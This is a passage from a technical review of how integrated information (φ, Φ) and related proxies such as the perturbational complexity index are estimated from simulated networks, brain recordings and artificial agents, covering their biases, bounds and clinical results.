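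They also used recordings from electrodes on the brain of an awake macaque. On 100 random selections of 14 channels, the algorithm made no errors with either measure. Checking every cut is infeasible with all 64 channels, so they compared the algorithm's answers for stochastic interaction with those of a slower random search. The two agreed on all 15 one-minute segments, which is good evidence, though not proof, that both found the weakest cut. Based on the fitted curves, a search with 100 units would take about three minutes for stochastic interaction and a little over two days for Φ_G.

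Normalising destroys submodularity, even for mutual information, so an analyst can have either the guarantee or a correction for the size of the cut, but not both. IIT 4.0's φ is even further from meeting the guarantee's conditions, because its one-way cuts can give a group and its complement different losses.

Toker and Sommer later proposed narrowing the search with spectral clustering, which treats correlations as link strengths and looks for groups with weak links between them. According to Kitazono and colleagues, the method calculates Φ_G only for the cuts that the clustering suggests and keeps the best. They warn that the clustering criterion can differ a lot from Φ_G. In the two pairs, for example, the coupled units have a correlation of 0 at any one moment and the uncoupled units have a correlation of 0.8, so clustering on those correlations would split the coupled units and keep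 the uncoupled ones together.

### Fixed cuts and averages

Another way to save time is to choose the cut by some other rule instead of searching for the weakest one. Toker and Sommer compared three options in 2016. One considers only cuts into equal halves, which still means 462 cuts for 12 units. Another splits the network into modules, groups with dense connections inside and sparse ones between them. A standard algorithm finds these quickly from thresholded correlations. The third is the "atomic" cut, which makes every unit a separate part. They also included causal density, which needs no cut.

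As a test, they simulated 15 random networks of 12 units, then cut each network into two equal halves in all 462 possible ways. They recorded every version 20 times and tested whether a measure was significantly higher for the intact network. They conclude that the modular and atomic cuts both give quick and reliable results.

A measure can pass this test without detecting that a network has split into disconnected parts. For two copies of the coupled pair with no connection between them, the whole-minus-sum measure gives 0.83 bits across the atomic cut, although the weakest cut, between the pairs, loses nothing. Severing a network removes connections, so the atomic value falls, but not to 0. Any fixed cut has this limitation, because the loss at the weakest cut can be lower than the loss at the chosen one. A fixed cut can show that integration across that division has gone up or down, but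 not that the system is a whole.

### What a finite recording does to the score

Estimates of information from a finite recording are too high on average, because chance coincidences look like dependence. If a system's next state is in fact independent of its present one, counting states gives an average excess of roughly

(*k* − 1)² / (2*N* ln 2) bits

where *k* is the number of states and *N* the number of recorded transitions. Four units that each toss a fair coin at every step have 16 states, so 1,000 transitions yield about 0.16 bits of spurious information for the whole. Each pair of units has only four states and yields 0.0065 bits. The whole-minus-sum measure across a split into pairs therefore averages about 0.15 bits for four coins.

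For Gaussian signals that are pure, unrelated noise, the excess across a cut into groups of *a* and *b* channels is roughly *ab*/(*N* ln 2) bits. With 64 channels and 6,000 samples, the size of the macaque segments, the excess is 0.25 bits for equal halves and 0.015 bits for isolating one channel. This bias steers an unnormalised search towards isolating single channels. The search also adds a downward error, since the lowest of thousands of noisy estimates is likely to be too low by chance.

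Doubling the length of a recording halves the upward bias. A comparison between sleep and waking is therefore unfair if one recording is shorter, for example because the analyst discarded more of it for muscle noise. Trimming the recordings to equal length removes this problem. The analyst can then estimate the remaining bias from control data with the same number of samples, and should run the whole search for the weakest cut on each control as well.

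| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the time points, all channels together | Relations between channels at one moment | All dependence over time |
| Shift one part in time by a large random amount | Each part's own dynamics | Relations between the parts |
| Randomise phases, separately for each channel | Each channel's power at every frequency | Relations between channels |
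| Randomise phases, identically for all channels | All linear relations | Non-linear relations |

Phase randomisation breaks a signal into sine waves, gives each wave a random starting point and adds them up again. Using the same random phases for all channels is pointless with a Gaussian measure. The measure depends only on variances and covariances, which this control preserves, so the control must get the same score as the original. The expected score on a control is not always 0. After a joint shuffle, the uncoupled pair still has 0.737 bits of stochastic interaction, because the channels remain correlated at each moment.

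The time lag between "present" and "next" matters as much as the length of the recording. For the coupled pair, the whole-minus-sum measure is 0.415 bits at a lag of one step, 0 at two steps and 0.023 at three. It is zero at two steps for the same reason as for the copying pair sampled at every second update. If the lag is much shorter than the time the signals take to change, each channel predicts itself almost perfectly, and the measure becomes a small difference between large numbers. Trying many lags and reporting only the highest score biases the result further upward. It is safer to fix the lag in advance or report the scores for all the lags tried.

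Drift is a slow change in the signal, caused for example by an electrode gradually losing contact. Suppose two channels carry unrelated noise with a variance of 1, and both averages rise by 2 halfway through the recording. Over the whole recording, causal density is 0.085 bits and stochastic interaction is 0.217, though neither channel affects the other. The whole-minus-sum measure is only 0.009, because it subtracts the shared change once for each channel. This drift gives nearly the same score at a lag of 100 steps as at one, whereas the effect of real influence usually fades as the lag grows. The score also disappears if the analyst treats the two halves of the recording separately.

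To estimate an error bar for φ, the analyst can resample the recording in blocks longer than the span over which the signal depends on its past, and repeat the search on each resample, since a different cut may be the weakest. The spread of the results shows how much the value varies by chance. This works well when a small error in the estimated probabilities causes a small error in φ, but it can sometimes cause a large one.

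### Jumps in φ

He and colleagues show that φ can jump because IIT 4.0 chooses a cut by one quantity, its loss per connection, and reports another. In their four-unit parity network, suppose every unit is right with probability 421/512, or about 82 per cent. Severing the three inputs to one unit loses 0.33 bits. Severing all twelve inputs loses 1.31 bits, which is the same amount per connection. The tie goes to the larger loss, which the cap on φ then lowers to 1.13 bits. A tiny change in one unit's reliability breaks the tie:

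| Reliability of one unit | Units whose inputs the winning cut severs | φ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A trace lower than the others | That unit | 0.33 |
| Equal to the others | All four | 1.13 |
| A trace higher than the others | The other three | 0.98 |

Reducing the reliability by 0.00000006 lowers φ from 1.13 to 0.33. Φ is much steadier in this case, changing by 0.02 per cent when the same reliability changes by 0.0001.

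Jumps in φ don't depend on exact ties, which are unlikely in nature. He and colleagues describe another parity network in which all four reliabilities differ. One cut severs three connections and another severs ten. As the reliabilities vary, the cuts reach a point where both lose 0.089 bits per connection. On one side of this point φ is about 3 × 0.089 = 0.27 bits, and on the other it is about 10 × 0.089 = 0.89 bits. When they varied the parameters of 400 random networks, they found 849 jumps, 99 per cent of which changed φ by 25 to 100 per cent.

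The same thing can happen with recordings whenever the analyst normalises. In the example of four binary units, the split into pairs lost 0.8 bits, or 0.4 after normalising. If the loss from isolating one unit falls from 0.41 to 0.39 bits, that cut becomes the weakest and the reported value drops from 0.8 to 0.39. Choosing the cut by its unnormalised loss avoids these jumps but again favours cuts that isolate single units.

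Near a jump, a model can fit the data closely and still give the wrong φ. He and colleagues fitted networks of the correct form to 262,144 transitions, starting from states the experimenter had set. The fitted networks predicted transitions to within 0.00006 bits each, yet 1 per cent of them gave a φ that was wrong by more than 20 per cent. Resampling may not give a sensible error bar either. Near the edge in the second parity network, the resampled values would cluster around 0.27 and 0.89, and their average would be a value that φ doesn't take anywhere nearby.

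### Certifying that φ is at least some value

An experimenter who can't tell which side of a jump a system is on may still be able to show that φ exceeds some level. At the four-way tie, estimates of φ were off by 0.80 bits, the difference between 0.33 and 1.13. Both values are above 0.31, so the experimenter can show that φ exceeds 0.31 bits without deciding between them. From 65,536 transitions, He and colleagues could certify this bound in every simulated dataset, on both sides of the jump.

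Their least demanding test of the claim that φ is greater than *c* divides the probability of the data under a pre-specified mixture of possible mechanisms by their probability under the best-fitting mechanism for which the claim is false. Once this ratio reaches 20, the experimenter may assert the claim with at most a 5 per cent risk of asserting something false. This holds even if the experimenter checks after every trial and stops as soon as the ratio reaches 20.

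The number of trials needed depends on how hard it is to distinguish the true mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. Let *D*\* be the average evidence per trial against that alternative in the best available experiment, in natural-log units. A certificate with a 5 per cent error rate needs at least ln 20 / *D*\*, or about 3/*D*\*, trials on average. If *D*\* is 0, as it can be when units are hidden, no number of trials is enough.

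The number of trials needed to certify that φ exceeds *c* depends on how close the mechanism is to one for which that claim is false, not on how far φ is above *c*. On the high side of the edge in the second parity network, φ exceeds 0.5 bits by about 0.39 bits. Yet halving the distance to the edge quadruples the number of trials needed to certify that φ exceeds 0.5 bits, because a mechanism with a φ of 0.27 bits lies just across it. Claiming only that φ exceeds 0.25 bits would avoid this particular difficulty, since that is true on both sides of the edge. In simulations, certificates took 8 to 14 times the theoretical minimum number of trials. Among 6,000 mechanisms whose φ exceeded the claimed threshold by at least 0.13 bits, the 1 per cent that needed the most trials took at least 880 times the median number.

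Knowing a system's structure also reduces the amount of data needed. For a parity network with a φ above 1.004 bits, He and colleagues needed 7.5 million transitions when they estimated all 64 transition probabilities separately and required every one to fall in a narrow range. The ratio test needed a median of 39,000, but for it they assumed that they knew the wiring and that each unit's reliability was the same in every state. When both methods used those assumptions, the ratio test needed 4 to 13 times fewer transitions. The experimenter could also set every starting state in these experiments, so the same guarantee doesn't extend to passive brain recordings.

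### Bounds for a system nobody has mapped

Even when a system's wiring is unknown, φ under the capped formula has a surprisingly low upper limit. An equation in He and colleagues' supplement implies that φ for *n* binary units can't exceed the number *B* for which *B*(1 + 2^*B*) = *n*, which is about 2.7 bits for twenty units and about 31 bits for 86 billion. The limit can help detect a mistaken calculation, but it gives no reason to think that a particular system is anywhere near it.

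Zaeemzadeh and Tononi derive upper bounds for the components of Φ, assuming only that units update independently given the previous state. They find the most that a single distinction can contribute, then bound the sums over distinctions and relations. They also prove that distinctions whose units overlap can't all reach their individual maximum. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, states that the resulting upper bound on Φ grows as *N*² × 2^(2^*N*), up to a constant factor. For ten units that is about 10³¹⁰. Ten units with no connections at all satisfy the same assumption and have a Φ of 0, so knowing only a system's size barely narrows the range of possible Φ values.

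Mayeux supplies a bound from below, for one specific design. The units form a ring, and each switches on when an odd number of three units are on: itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. For any ring of at least eight units whose number is not a multiple of three, Mayeux proves that the whole ring has a higher φ than any part of it. With all units on, the proof also gives

Φ ≥ 2^⌊*N*²/8⌋ × 2^(−*N*) / (2*N*) − 1

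where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bound is negative, and so useless, for rings of up to 11 units, but it exceeds 26 million for 20 units and 10⁴⁶ for 40. A computer proof checker verified both results.

The bound grows so fast because the number of relations grows exponentially with the number of overlapping distinctions. Every run of three or more neighbouring units specifies a distinction, and in a ring of 20 the proof uses 81 runs that pass through the same unit. Any two or more of these runs overlap at that unit, so their distinctions form a relation. This gives about 2⁸¹ relations, each with at least a small positive value.

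However, the ring is deterministic, and Mayeux uses the 2023 formula. Under the 2026 cap, the ring's φ would be 0, so it would no longer qualify as a conscious system under IIT, whatever its Φ. Even under the older formula, one can apply the bound to a system only if one already knows that it has this exact wiring, and anyone who knows that can write down the transition table. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi hope to make bounds more useful by tying them to simple properties such as the density of connections. Density alone won't be enough, since each unit in Mayeux's ring has only three inputs however large the ring grows.

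## Measuring signal diversity and the response to a pulse instead

Bounding φ or searching for a system's weakest cut requires a model of how the system's units affect one another. Many researchers instead measure features that they expect an integrated system to have. According to IIT, every experience is a single whole and one of a great many possible experiences. A brain that supports experience should therefore be able to enter many different states, and a disturbance at one point should spread and affect different regions in different ways. Researchers look for a variety of states in recordings of spontaneous activity and test whether a disturbance spreads this way by sending a magnetic pulse into the cortex.

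### Counting the patterns in a recording

Lempel-Ziv complexity, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced in 1976, counts the new patterns that appear as one reads a string of digits from left to right. One extends the current piece by a digit at a time for as long as the same piece has occurred earlier in the string (the earlier copy may overlap it). The digit that makes the piece new also ends it, and the next piece begins. The string 011000101101 divides into

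0 | 1 | 10 | 001 | 01101

The first 0 and the first 1 are both new. The third piece begins with another 1, which has occurred before, but 10 has not. In the fourth piece, 00 has already occurred (as the fourth and fifth digits of the string), but 001 has not. The last piece repeats the opening 0110 and becomes new with the final 1. There are five pieces, so the complexity is 5. The string 010101010101 also contains six 1s, but it divides into 0 | 1 | 0101010101 and has a complexity of 3, which would stay the same if the alternation continued for 10,000 digits.

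To apply this to a brain recording, the analyst turns each channel into 0s and 1s, for example with a 1 whenever the signal is stronger than its average. The analyst then lists every channel's digit for the first moment, then for the second and so on, and counts the pieces in the resulting string. Studies cited in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function* (2026) found that the complexity of spontaneous activity drops under the anaesthetic propofol and in non-REM (NREM) sleep.

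Such a fall may mean only that the signal has slowed. If a channel's digits come from coin tosses and each result is held for five time steps, its string has about a fifth as many pieces as one with a new toss at every step. Brain waves are slower in deep sleep, so the analyst should compare the score with that of a phase-randomised copy of the signal, which has the same power at every frequency.

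Coalition entropy is a related measure that ignores the order of events. The analyst notes which channels are active together at each moment, then calculates the entropy of these "coalitions" over the whole recording. Two copying units that alternate between the states (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a coalition entropy of 1 bit. Shuffling the time points would leave it at 1 bit but usually raise the Lempel-Ziv complexity.

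Noise scores high on both measures. Two independent fair coins have a coalition entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for two binary channels, and 10,000 tosses of one coin divide into roughly 750 pieces. A loose electrode that picks up only static can therefore score higher than one attached to a working brain.

### State differentiation

In *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi work out what can be inferred about Φ (in the IIT 3.0 sense) from diversity. They define two measures, both of which require the full transition table. D₁ is the number of different states that the system can enter next from any starting state. D₂ measures how much those states differ. It is the sum of *u*(1 − *u*) over all units, where *u* is the probability that a unit will be on at the next step, given that all its inputs are equally likely.

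| What the two units do | D₁ | D₂ | Whole-minus-sum measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy each other | 4 | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| Copy themselves | 4 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Toss a coin each | 4 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Always switch off | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

For *n* binary units, Marshall and colleagues prove that the average of Φ over all states is at most

(2^*n* − 1) × (*n*/2) × (*n*D₁/2^(*n* + 1) + 2D₂)

This limit is 6 for the first three systems in the table and 0.75 for the last. Low differentiation therefore rules out a high average Φ, but the average can be 0 even when differentiation is high. Noise can also make D₁ uninformative. If every unit has any chance of error, the system can reach every state, and D₁ takes its maximum value whatever the wiring.

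For this reason, Marshall and colleagues use differentiation as a stand-in for Φ only in systems already known to be integrated. To check for integration, they suggest drawing an arrow from each unit to every unit it affects. If you can get from any unit to any other by following the arrows, the system is probably integrated. They consider integration a reasonable assumption for the healthy human cortex because it is so densely connected. But under anaesthesia or after a brain injury, integration is itself in doubt, since connections that are still in place may not be working normally.

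The analyst must also leave out units that don't belong to the integrated system, because adding unrelated units raises differentiation without changing Φ. Strictly, identifying which units belong requires the φ calculation the analyst wanted to avoid.

An experimenter can use sights and sounds to drive the system through its states instead of setting the units one by one. This also assumes that the system is coupled to its surroundings. Marshall and colleagues tested the approach on 46 evolved animats, each with three or four internal units and at least one working sensor. They fed the sensors random input for 4,608 steps. On average, estimates of D₁ from the states the animats visited were off by 7.8 per cent, and estimates of D₂ by 12.5 per cent.

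A dreaming brain violates the second assumption. It can still produce varied activity, but it blocks most signals from the senses, so the experimenter would underestimate its differentiation. Even when someone is awake, the result depends on the stimulus. Marshall and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which film clips evoked much more varied activity than white noise, although the noise had at least as much entropy. A camera has a Φ of 0, but it would also enter a huge number of states if pointed at the same film clips.

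### Following a pulse through the cortex

A pulse tests whether activity in one place affects activity elsewhere. In the coupled pair of noisy signals used earlier to compare measures, half of each unit's value passes to the other unit at each step. In the uncoupled pair, each unit keeps half of its own value, and the two units share only noise. If an experimenter pushes unit A up by 1 many times and averages the responses, B in the coupled pair is 0.5 higher one step later, and A is 0.25 higher the step after that. In the uncoupled pair, A is 0.5 higher after one step and 0.25 higher after two, while B's average doesn't change. The shared noise averages out because it isn't timed to the pushes.

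Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, built the perturbational complexity index (PCI) on this principle. They argue that noise, muscle activity and common drivers barely affect PCI, whereas they do affect measures of spontaneous activity. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* gives another reason to use a pulse, since similar patterns of activity can occur with and without consciousness.

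The procedure starts with a coil held against the scalp. In *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe running a current of about 5,000 amperes through the coil for a few hundred microseconds. The changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the cortex below, concentrated in an area of roughly 8 to 12 square centimetres for the usual figure-of-eight coil. Ziemann and colleagues strongly recommend tracking the coil's position, because small shifts would stimulate a slightly different area.

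In the 2013 study, Casali and colleagues recorded the response with 60 scalp electrodes. In their worked example, they averaged it over 150 pulses, which reduced fluctuations unrelated to the pulse by a factor of about 12. They then used a model of the head to estimate the current at many points in the cortex. For each point at each moment, they wrote 1 if the current was larger than chance fluctuations would explain, and 0 otherwise. This produced a grid covering the first 300 milliseconds, with a row for each point and a column for each moment.

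The last step is to compress the grid. If *c* is its Lempel-Ziv complexity, *L* the number of entries and *H* the entropy of a single entry, given the proportion of 1s, then

PCI = *c* × log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*)

This compares the response with a random scatter of the same number of 1s, which would have a PCI close to 1 in a large enough grid. The formula doesn't work for short strings. It gives 0.90 for the alternating 12-digit string above and 1.49 for the irregular one. It is also unreliable when the pulse evokes almost no significant response, because *H* is then close to 0.

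PCI is low if the response stays local, because the 1s are bunched in a few rows. It is also low if many regions respond in the same way, because the rows repeat one another. Casali and colleagues show both cases in one volunteer. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off a varied chain of responses across the cortex, with a PCI of 0.51. In NREM sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse in NREM sleep produced a wave over much of the cortex, but the PCI was only 0.23 because the regions all responded alike.

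A high PCI doesn't show that a network has feedback. Activity can also spread through a loop-free network, such as the row-by-row twins described earlier, and if the units respond differently from one another, the pattern will be hard to compress. The pulse shows that the stimulated site affects other sites, but not that they affect it in return.

### Results in volunteers and patients

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 208 sessions with 52 people, of whom 32 were healthy and 20 had brain injuries.

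| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Partly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Emerged from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
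| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

Among the healthy volunteers, PCI values for alert wakefulness don't overlap with those for NREM sleep and full anaesthesia. The site and strength of the pulse made no significant difference to PCI. One volunteer scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. This may mean that PCI follows experience rather than responsiveness, though one sleeper is very little evidence. The anaesthetised volunteers were called unconscious because they didn't respond to shaking or pain, which doesn't rule out experience.

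Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, therefore calibrated PCI on 102 healthy people and 48 brain-injured patients who could say whether they had been conscious. The benchmark conditions included states in which people have experiences but are cut off from their surroundings. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. The researchers chose the cut-off using this same group, which makes a perfect score easier to get, but 0.31 was also the highest value for an unconscious volunteer in 2013.

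They then applied the cut-off to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, who show fleeting but clear signs of awareness, 36 (94.7 per cent) scored above it. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from 82 to 99 per cent.

Nine of the 43 patients in a vegetative state also scored above the cut-off. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that they can't express. Their high scores could also be false alarms, and no one can tell which because none of the nine could report whether they were conscious. For the same reason, the false-alarm rate is known only for the benchmark group, and it could be higher in patients with severe brain damage.

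*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) attributes the loss of complexity in unresponsive patients with low PCI values to brief silences like those of deep sleep. During these silences, neurons stop firing, which breaks the chain of effects. If this is right, a low PCI doesn't necessarily mean that the connections are gone.

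Other hospitals have taken up the method, though not always independently. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues used it at a neurology centre in Moscow (*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, 2020), but their co-authors included Casarotto and Comanducci, who had led the 2016 study in Milan.

### Clinical work in 2025 and 2026

*A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025) analyses the response to the pulse differently, by breaking it down into a few patterns that together make up most of the signal. Responses from patients with disorders of consciousness took fewer patterns to describe than those from healthy people, and were largely confined to the early part of the 300 milliseconds. This agrees with the PCI results without using Lempel-Ziv compression, so the difference between patients and healthy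 people doesn't seem to depend on that algorithm.

Researchers are also studying the response to pulses under more drugs. Ketamine is informative because it can leave people unresponsive but dreaming, and Casali and colleagues had said that PCI still needed to be tested with it. Marshall and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which the cortex under ketamine responded to pulses with patterns that were both integrated and varied, as the theory predicts. Much less is known about the sedative dexmedetomidine. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, the protocol for a pilot trial in healthy volunteers, reports that only one earlier study in humans had combined magnetic pulses with EEG under this drug, and that the drug's effect on complexity was unknown.

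The equipment is expensive, and Ziemann and colleagues warn that pulses to severely damaged areas may evoke no response. Clinicians can stimulate several sites and, as *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes, usually keep the highest PCI. This guards against missing a healthy area, but taking the highest of several noisy values biases the score upwards, so patients and the benchmark group should have similar numbers of stimulation sites.

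Other groups try to avoid the coil. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* proposes a measure that needs no pulse. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* replaces the pulse with sounds and calculates a similar index from the response. Combining the responses to the start of a sound and to a change in it could distinguish individual minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones. But sounds evoke a cortical response only if the ears and auditory pathways work, so a deaf patient could score low while fully conscious.

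### Other theories and other kinds of brain

The calibration relies on people who can report their experience. Applying the cut-off to a patient who can't do so means assuming that PCI and consciousness are related in the same way in a badly damaged brain. Results from locked-in patients support this assumption, since these patients have severe injuries but can still answer questions with their eyes. However, Casali and colleagues tested only two of them.

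Barrett and colleagues say the results support the general idea that consciousness goes with integration and variety, but are equally compatible with weaker versions of IIT. They add that the results arguably also fit global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Such a broadcast would also carry the effects of a pulse to many regions. PCI's success with patients therefore gives little support to IIT's specific formula.

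The cut-off of 0.31 has no meaning for a system that is built differently, because it depends on scalp electrodes, a model of the human head, a significance threshold and a window of 300 milliseconds. Animal researchers often place electrodes inside the brain and record the firing of neurons, and *Thermodynamics of consciousness* gives the index a separate name when it is calculated from these recordings. That version would also need its own cut-off, and since animals can't report what they experience, researchers would have to calibrate it against states such as waking and anaesthesia.

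### Sending a pulse through an artificial network

In an artificial network, an experimenter can disturb any unit and record all the others. In a brain, the threshold that turns the response into 0s and 1s separates the effect of the pulse from background fluctuations. But a network that always gives the same output for the same input has no such fluctuations, so even the smallest change is an effect of the pulse. The experimenter has to choose the threshold on some other basis, and the measured complexity can depend on that choice.

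*A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) was an early attempt to bridge PCI and IIT with a measure that combined perturbation and compression. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), Phua later tested a version of PCI on small agents trained to imitate a program that already had the right actions. One kind of agent had a memory of 64 recurrent units. Another also had a workspace, which stored information in four slots and broadcast it to the part that chose the next action.

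The response to a disturbance was less complex in the workspace agent than in the agents without a workspace. If the index measured integration in any architecture, one might expect the opposite, because a workspace makes more of the agent depend on shared information. Phua attributes the result to the workspace acting as a bottleneck. Everything downstream depends on the same few numbers, so activity in different parts becomes redundant and compresses well. Phua also warns that failure and noise can inflate complexity in these agents, and so reports the difference in complexity between correct and incorrect trials.

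Phua didn't calculate φ or Φ for the agents. The index may have missed an increase in integration, or the workspace may have made the agents more tightly coupled in the engineering sense without making them more integrated in IIT's sense. Either way, you can't rank two architectures by integration from this score alone.

In *Beyond mimicry*, Niazi (2026) nevertheless proposes perturbational complexity as one of four components in a battery of tests for machines, and describes the battery as independent of what a system is made of. Judging by Phua's agents, the scores would still depend heavily on how the system is organised. Researchers could set a separate cut-off for each design, but to calibrate it they would need machines already known to be conscious or unconscious.

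## Checking a proxy where the answer is known

Researchers can test estimates of integrated information on simulated networks and human volunteers, but they can't calibrate an index on machines whose consciousness is in doubt. In a simulated network of a few units, they can compute Φ exactly. In a larger simulation, they still know the wiring. When a volunteer is anaesthetised and then wakes up, researchers know which way the value should move if IIT is right.

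### Approximations and proxies

Barrett and colleagues argue that every attempt to measure Φ in a brain has produced a proxy, not an approximation. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because both give a definite path and physicists can work out how far apart the two can be. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because no formula connects them. On this account, Φ in a brain is like the standard of living, because IIT gives no value for a system whose activity has memory, so a measure's error can't be bounded. Barrett and colleagues add that existing measures reflect at most two of the six properties of experience from which IIT starts.

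The same number can approximate one quantity and be a proxy for another. An estimate of the transfer entropy between two EEG channels approximates the transfer entropy between those two signals, because it gets closer to the true value as the recording gets longer. But it is only a proxy for the flow of information between the patches of cortex underneath.

Proponents of IIT have used the stronger word "approximation". Barrett and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Tononi and colleagues as an example of the claim that approximations of Φ work on experimental data. A defender of that claim could fix the grain. Once the analyst has chosen the units, the time step and the states and has a complete transition table, φ and Φ have definite values, and the certificates of He and colleagues give a guaranteed lower limit on φ. But IIT's own value is the highest over all grains, and nobody can say how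 far the value at one chosen grain is from that maximum. "Approximation" therefore seems right for some calculations on simulated networks with indivisible units, but not for anything computed from scalp electrodes.

A proxy can still be a good one, and simulated networks are the place to find out.

### Small networks with exact values

In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) generated 2,032 random networks of three to six binary units. Each unit adds up its inputs, which count as +1 or −1, and switches on at the next step if the total is at least 1. They calculated IIT 3.0's Φ for each network in each state and took the highest value as the network's peak Φ. They could not go much beyond six units because each added unit multiplies the computation by more than 50. The practical limit is about 10 to 12 units.

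They then compared the peak with two kinds of estimate. Shortcuts follow the official calculation but skip some of the work. Heuristics are separate measures that need less computation and capture some of the same intuitions.

| Estimate | Correlation with peak Φ | Needs the transition table? |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only cuts that isolate one unit | 0.999 | Yes |
| Assume that a cut creates no new distinctions | 0.999 | Yes |
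| Drop units that cannot belong, and treat the rest as the conscious system | 0.987 | Yes |
| Treat the whole network as the conscious system | 0.977 | Yes |
| Calculate Φ for five random states only | 0.859 | Yes |
| Φ in the IIT 2.0 sense | 0.838 | Yes |
| Number of reachable states, D₁ | 0.827 | Yes |
| Decoder-based measure, Φ* | 0.816 | No |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.722 | No |
| Variance of the units, D₂ | 0.718 | Yes |
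| Coalition entropy | 0.711 | No |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.537 | No |
| Mutual information between the parts | 0.306 | No |

The first five rows compare the values themselves, and the rest compare only the rank order.

Two of the shortcuts each bound the true Φ from one side. The first searches fewer cuts, so it can't find a weaker cut than the full search does, and its value is never below the true Φ. The second uses the Φ of the whole network, which is one of the candidates for the conscious system, so its value is never above the true Φ. Because the true Φ lies between their values, both count as approximations even by the standard of Barrett and colleagues. But they still require the full table, and the computation they need still grows exponentially. Nilsen and colleagues say that the shortcuts only marginally increase the size of network that one can analyse.

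Φ* did best among the measures that need only a recording, but its score was inflated because most of the networks had a peak Φ of exactly 0 or 1. A network with a value of 0 is not integrated, and one with a value of 1 is usually a simple one-way loop. Without these networks, the correlation fell to 0.698 for Φ*, 0.703 for D₁ and 0.616 for Lempel-Ziv complexity. At a rank correlation of 0.7, a measure accounts for only about half of the variation in rank.

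A low score was also more informative than a high one. Networks that scored low on Φ*, D₁ or Lempel-Ziv complexity generally had a low peak Φ, but those that scored high could have almost any peak Φ. One cluster had a high Φ* but a peak Φ close to 0. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that the better heuristics may be useful for comparing groups of networks but are unreliable for an individual one, which seriously limits their use for assessing a single patient or machine.

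This was an easier test than a brain recording would be. The researchers put each network into every possible state and recorded what followed, so the data for the heuristics had no noise, missing units or unvisited states. Pooling networks of different sizes may also have raised the correlations, since both Φ and the number of reachable states tend to grow with size. Earlier work on evolved networks had found lower correlations for D₁ and Lempel-Ziv complexity. Nilsen and colleagues think this is probably because those networks used other kinds of logic gate. If so, a correlation measured in one family of small networks may not hold in another, and there is little reason to expect it to hold in a cortex.

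The benchmark is also out of date. All 2,032 of its networks are deterministic, so each would have a φ of 0 under the 2026 cap. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with noisy units and IIT 4.0 to learn how well any heuristic tracks the theory's current quantities.

### Simulated signals with known wiring

*Measuring Integrated Information* tested the six measures for continuous recordings on simulated Gaussian signals. These signals have no limits on their range, so IIT gives no exact Φ to compare the measures with. The researchers did know the wiring and the noise, so they changed one or the other and checked whether each measure responded sensibly, rising as the connections got stronger and falling as shared noise made the units more alike.

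The measures often moved in opposite directions. One example is the pair from the earlier table of measures, in which each unit affects itself and the other with a weight of 0.4. When the correlation between the units' noise rises from 0 to 0.9, the total information from one moment to the next stays at 0.74 bits. The whole-minus-sum measure falls from 0.12 to −0.65 bits and causal density falls from 0.15 to 0.02, but stochastic interaction rises from 0.30 to 1.24.

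In networks of eight units, whether a single measure rises or falls as shared noise changes can depend on the wiring. The researchers varied the noise in a network that an earlier study had optimised for a high whole-minus-sum score, and then in randomly connected networks.

| Measure | Optimised eight-unit network | Random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum, Φ_E | Stays positive | Falls |
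| Stochastic interaction, Φ̃ | Rises | Rises |
| Decoder-based, Φ* | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Geometric, Φ_G | Rises slightly | Rises |
| Integrated synergy, ψ | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Causal density, CD | Falls slightly | Falls |

Suppose an anaesthetic makes the inputs to different brain regions more alike. An analyst could use this table to predict the effect on stochastic interaction and probably on causal density. The effect on Φ* and ψ would depend on wiring that the analyst doesn't know.

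The measures agreed more when the researchers compared six ways of wiring eight units together, with independent noise. The fully connected network ranked last on all six measures. A one-way ring ranked first on four of them and second on causal density and stochastic interaction, behind one of the optimised networks. But Φ_G and ψ gave the same order as the total information, which takes no account of parts, so the extra work of dividing the system did not change the ranking for those two measures in this comparison.

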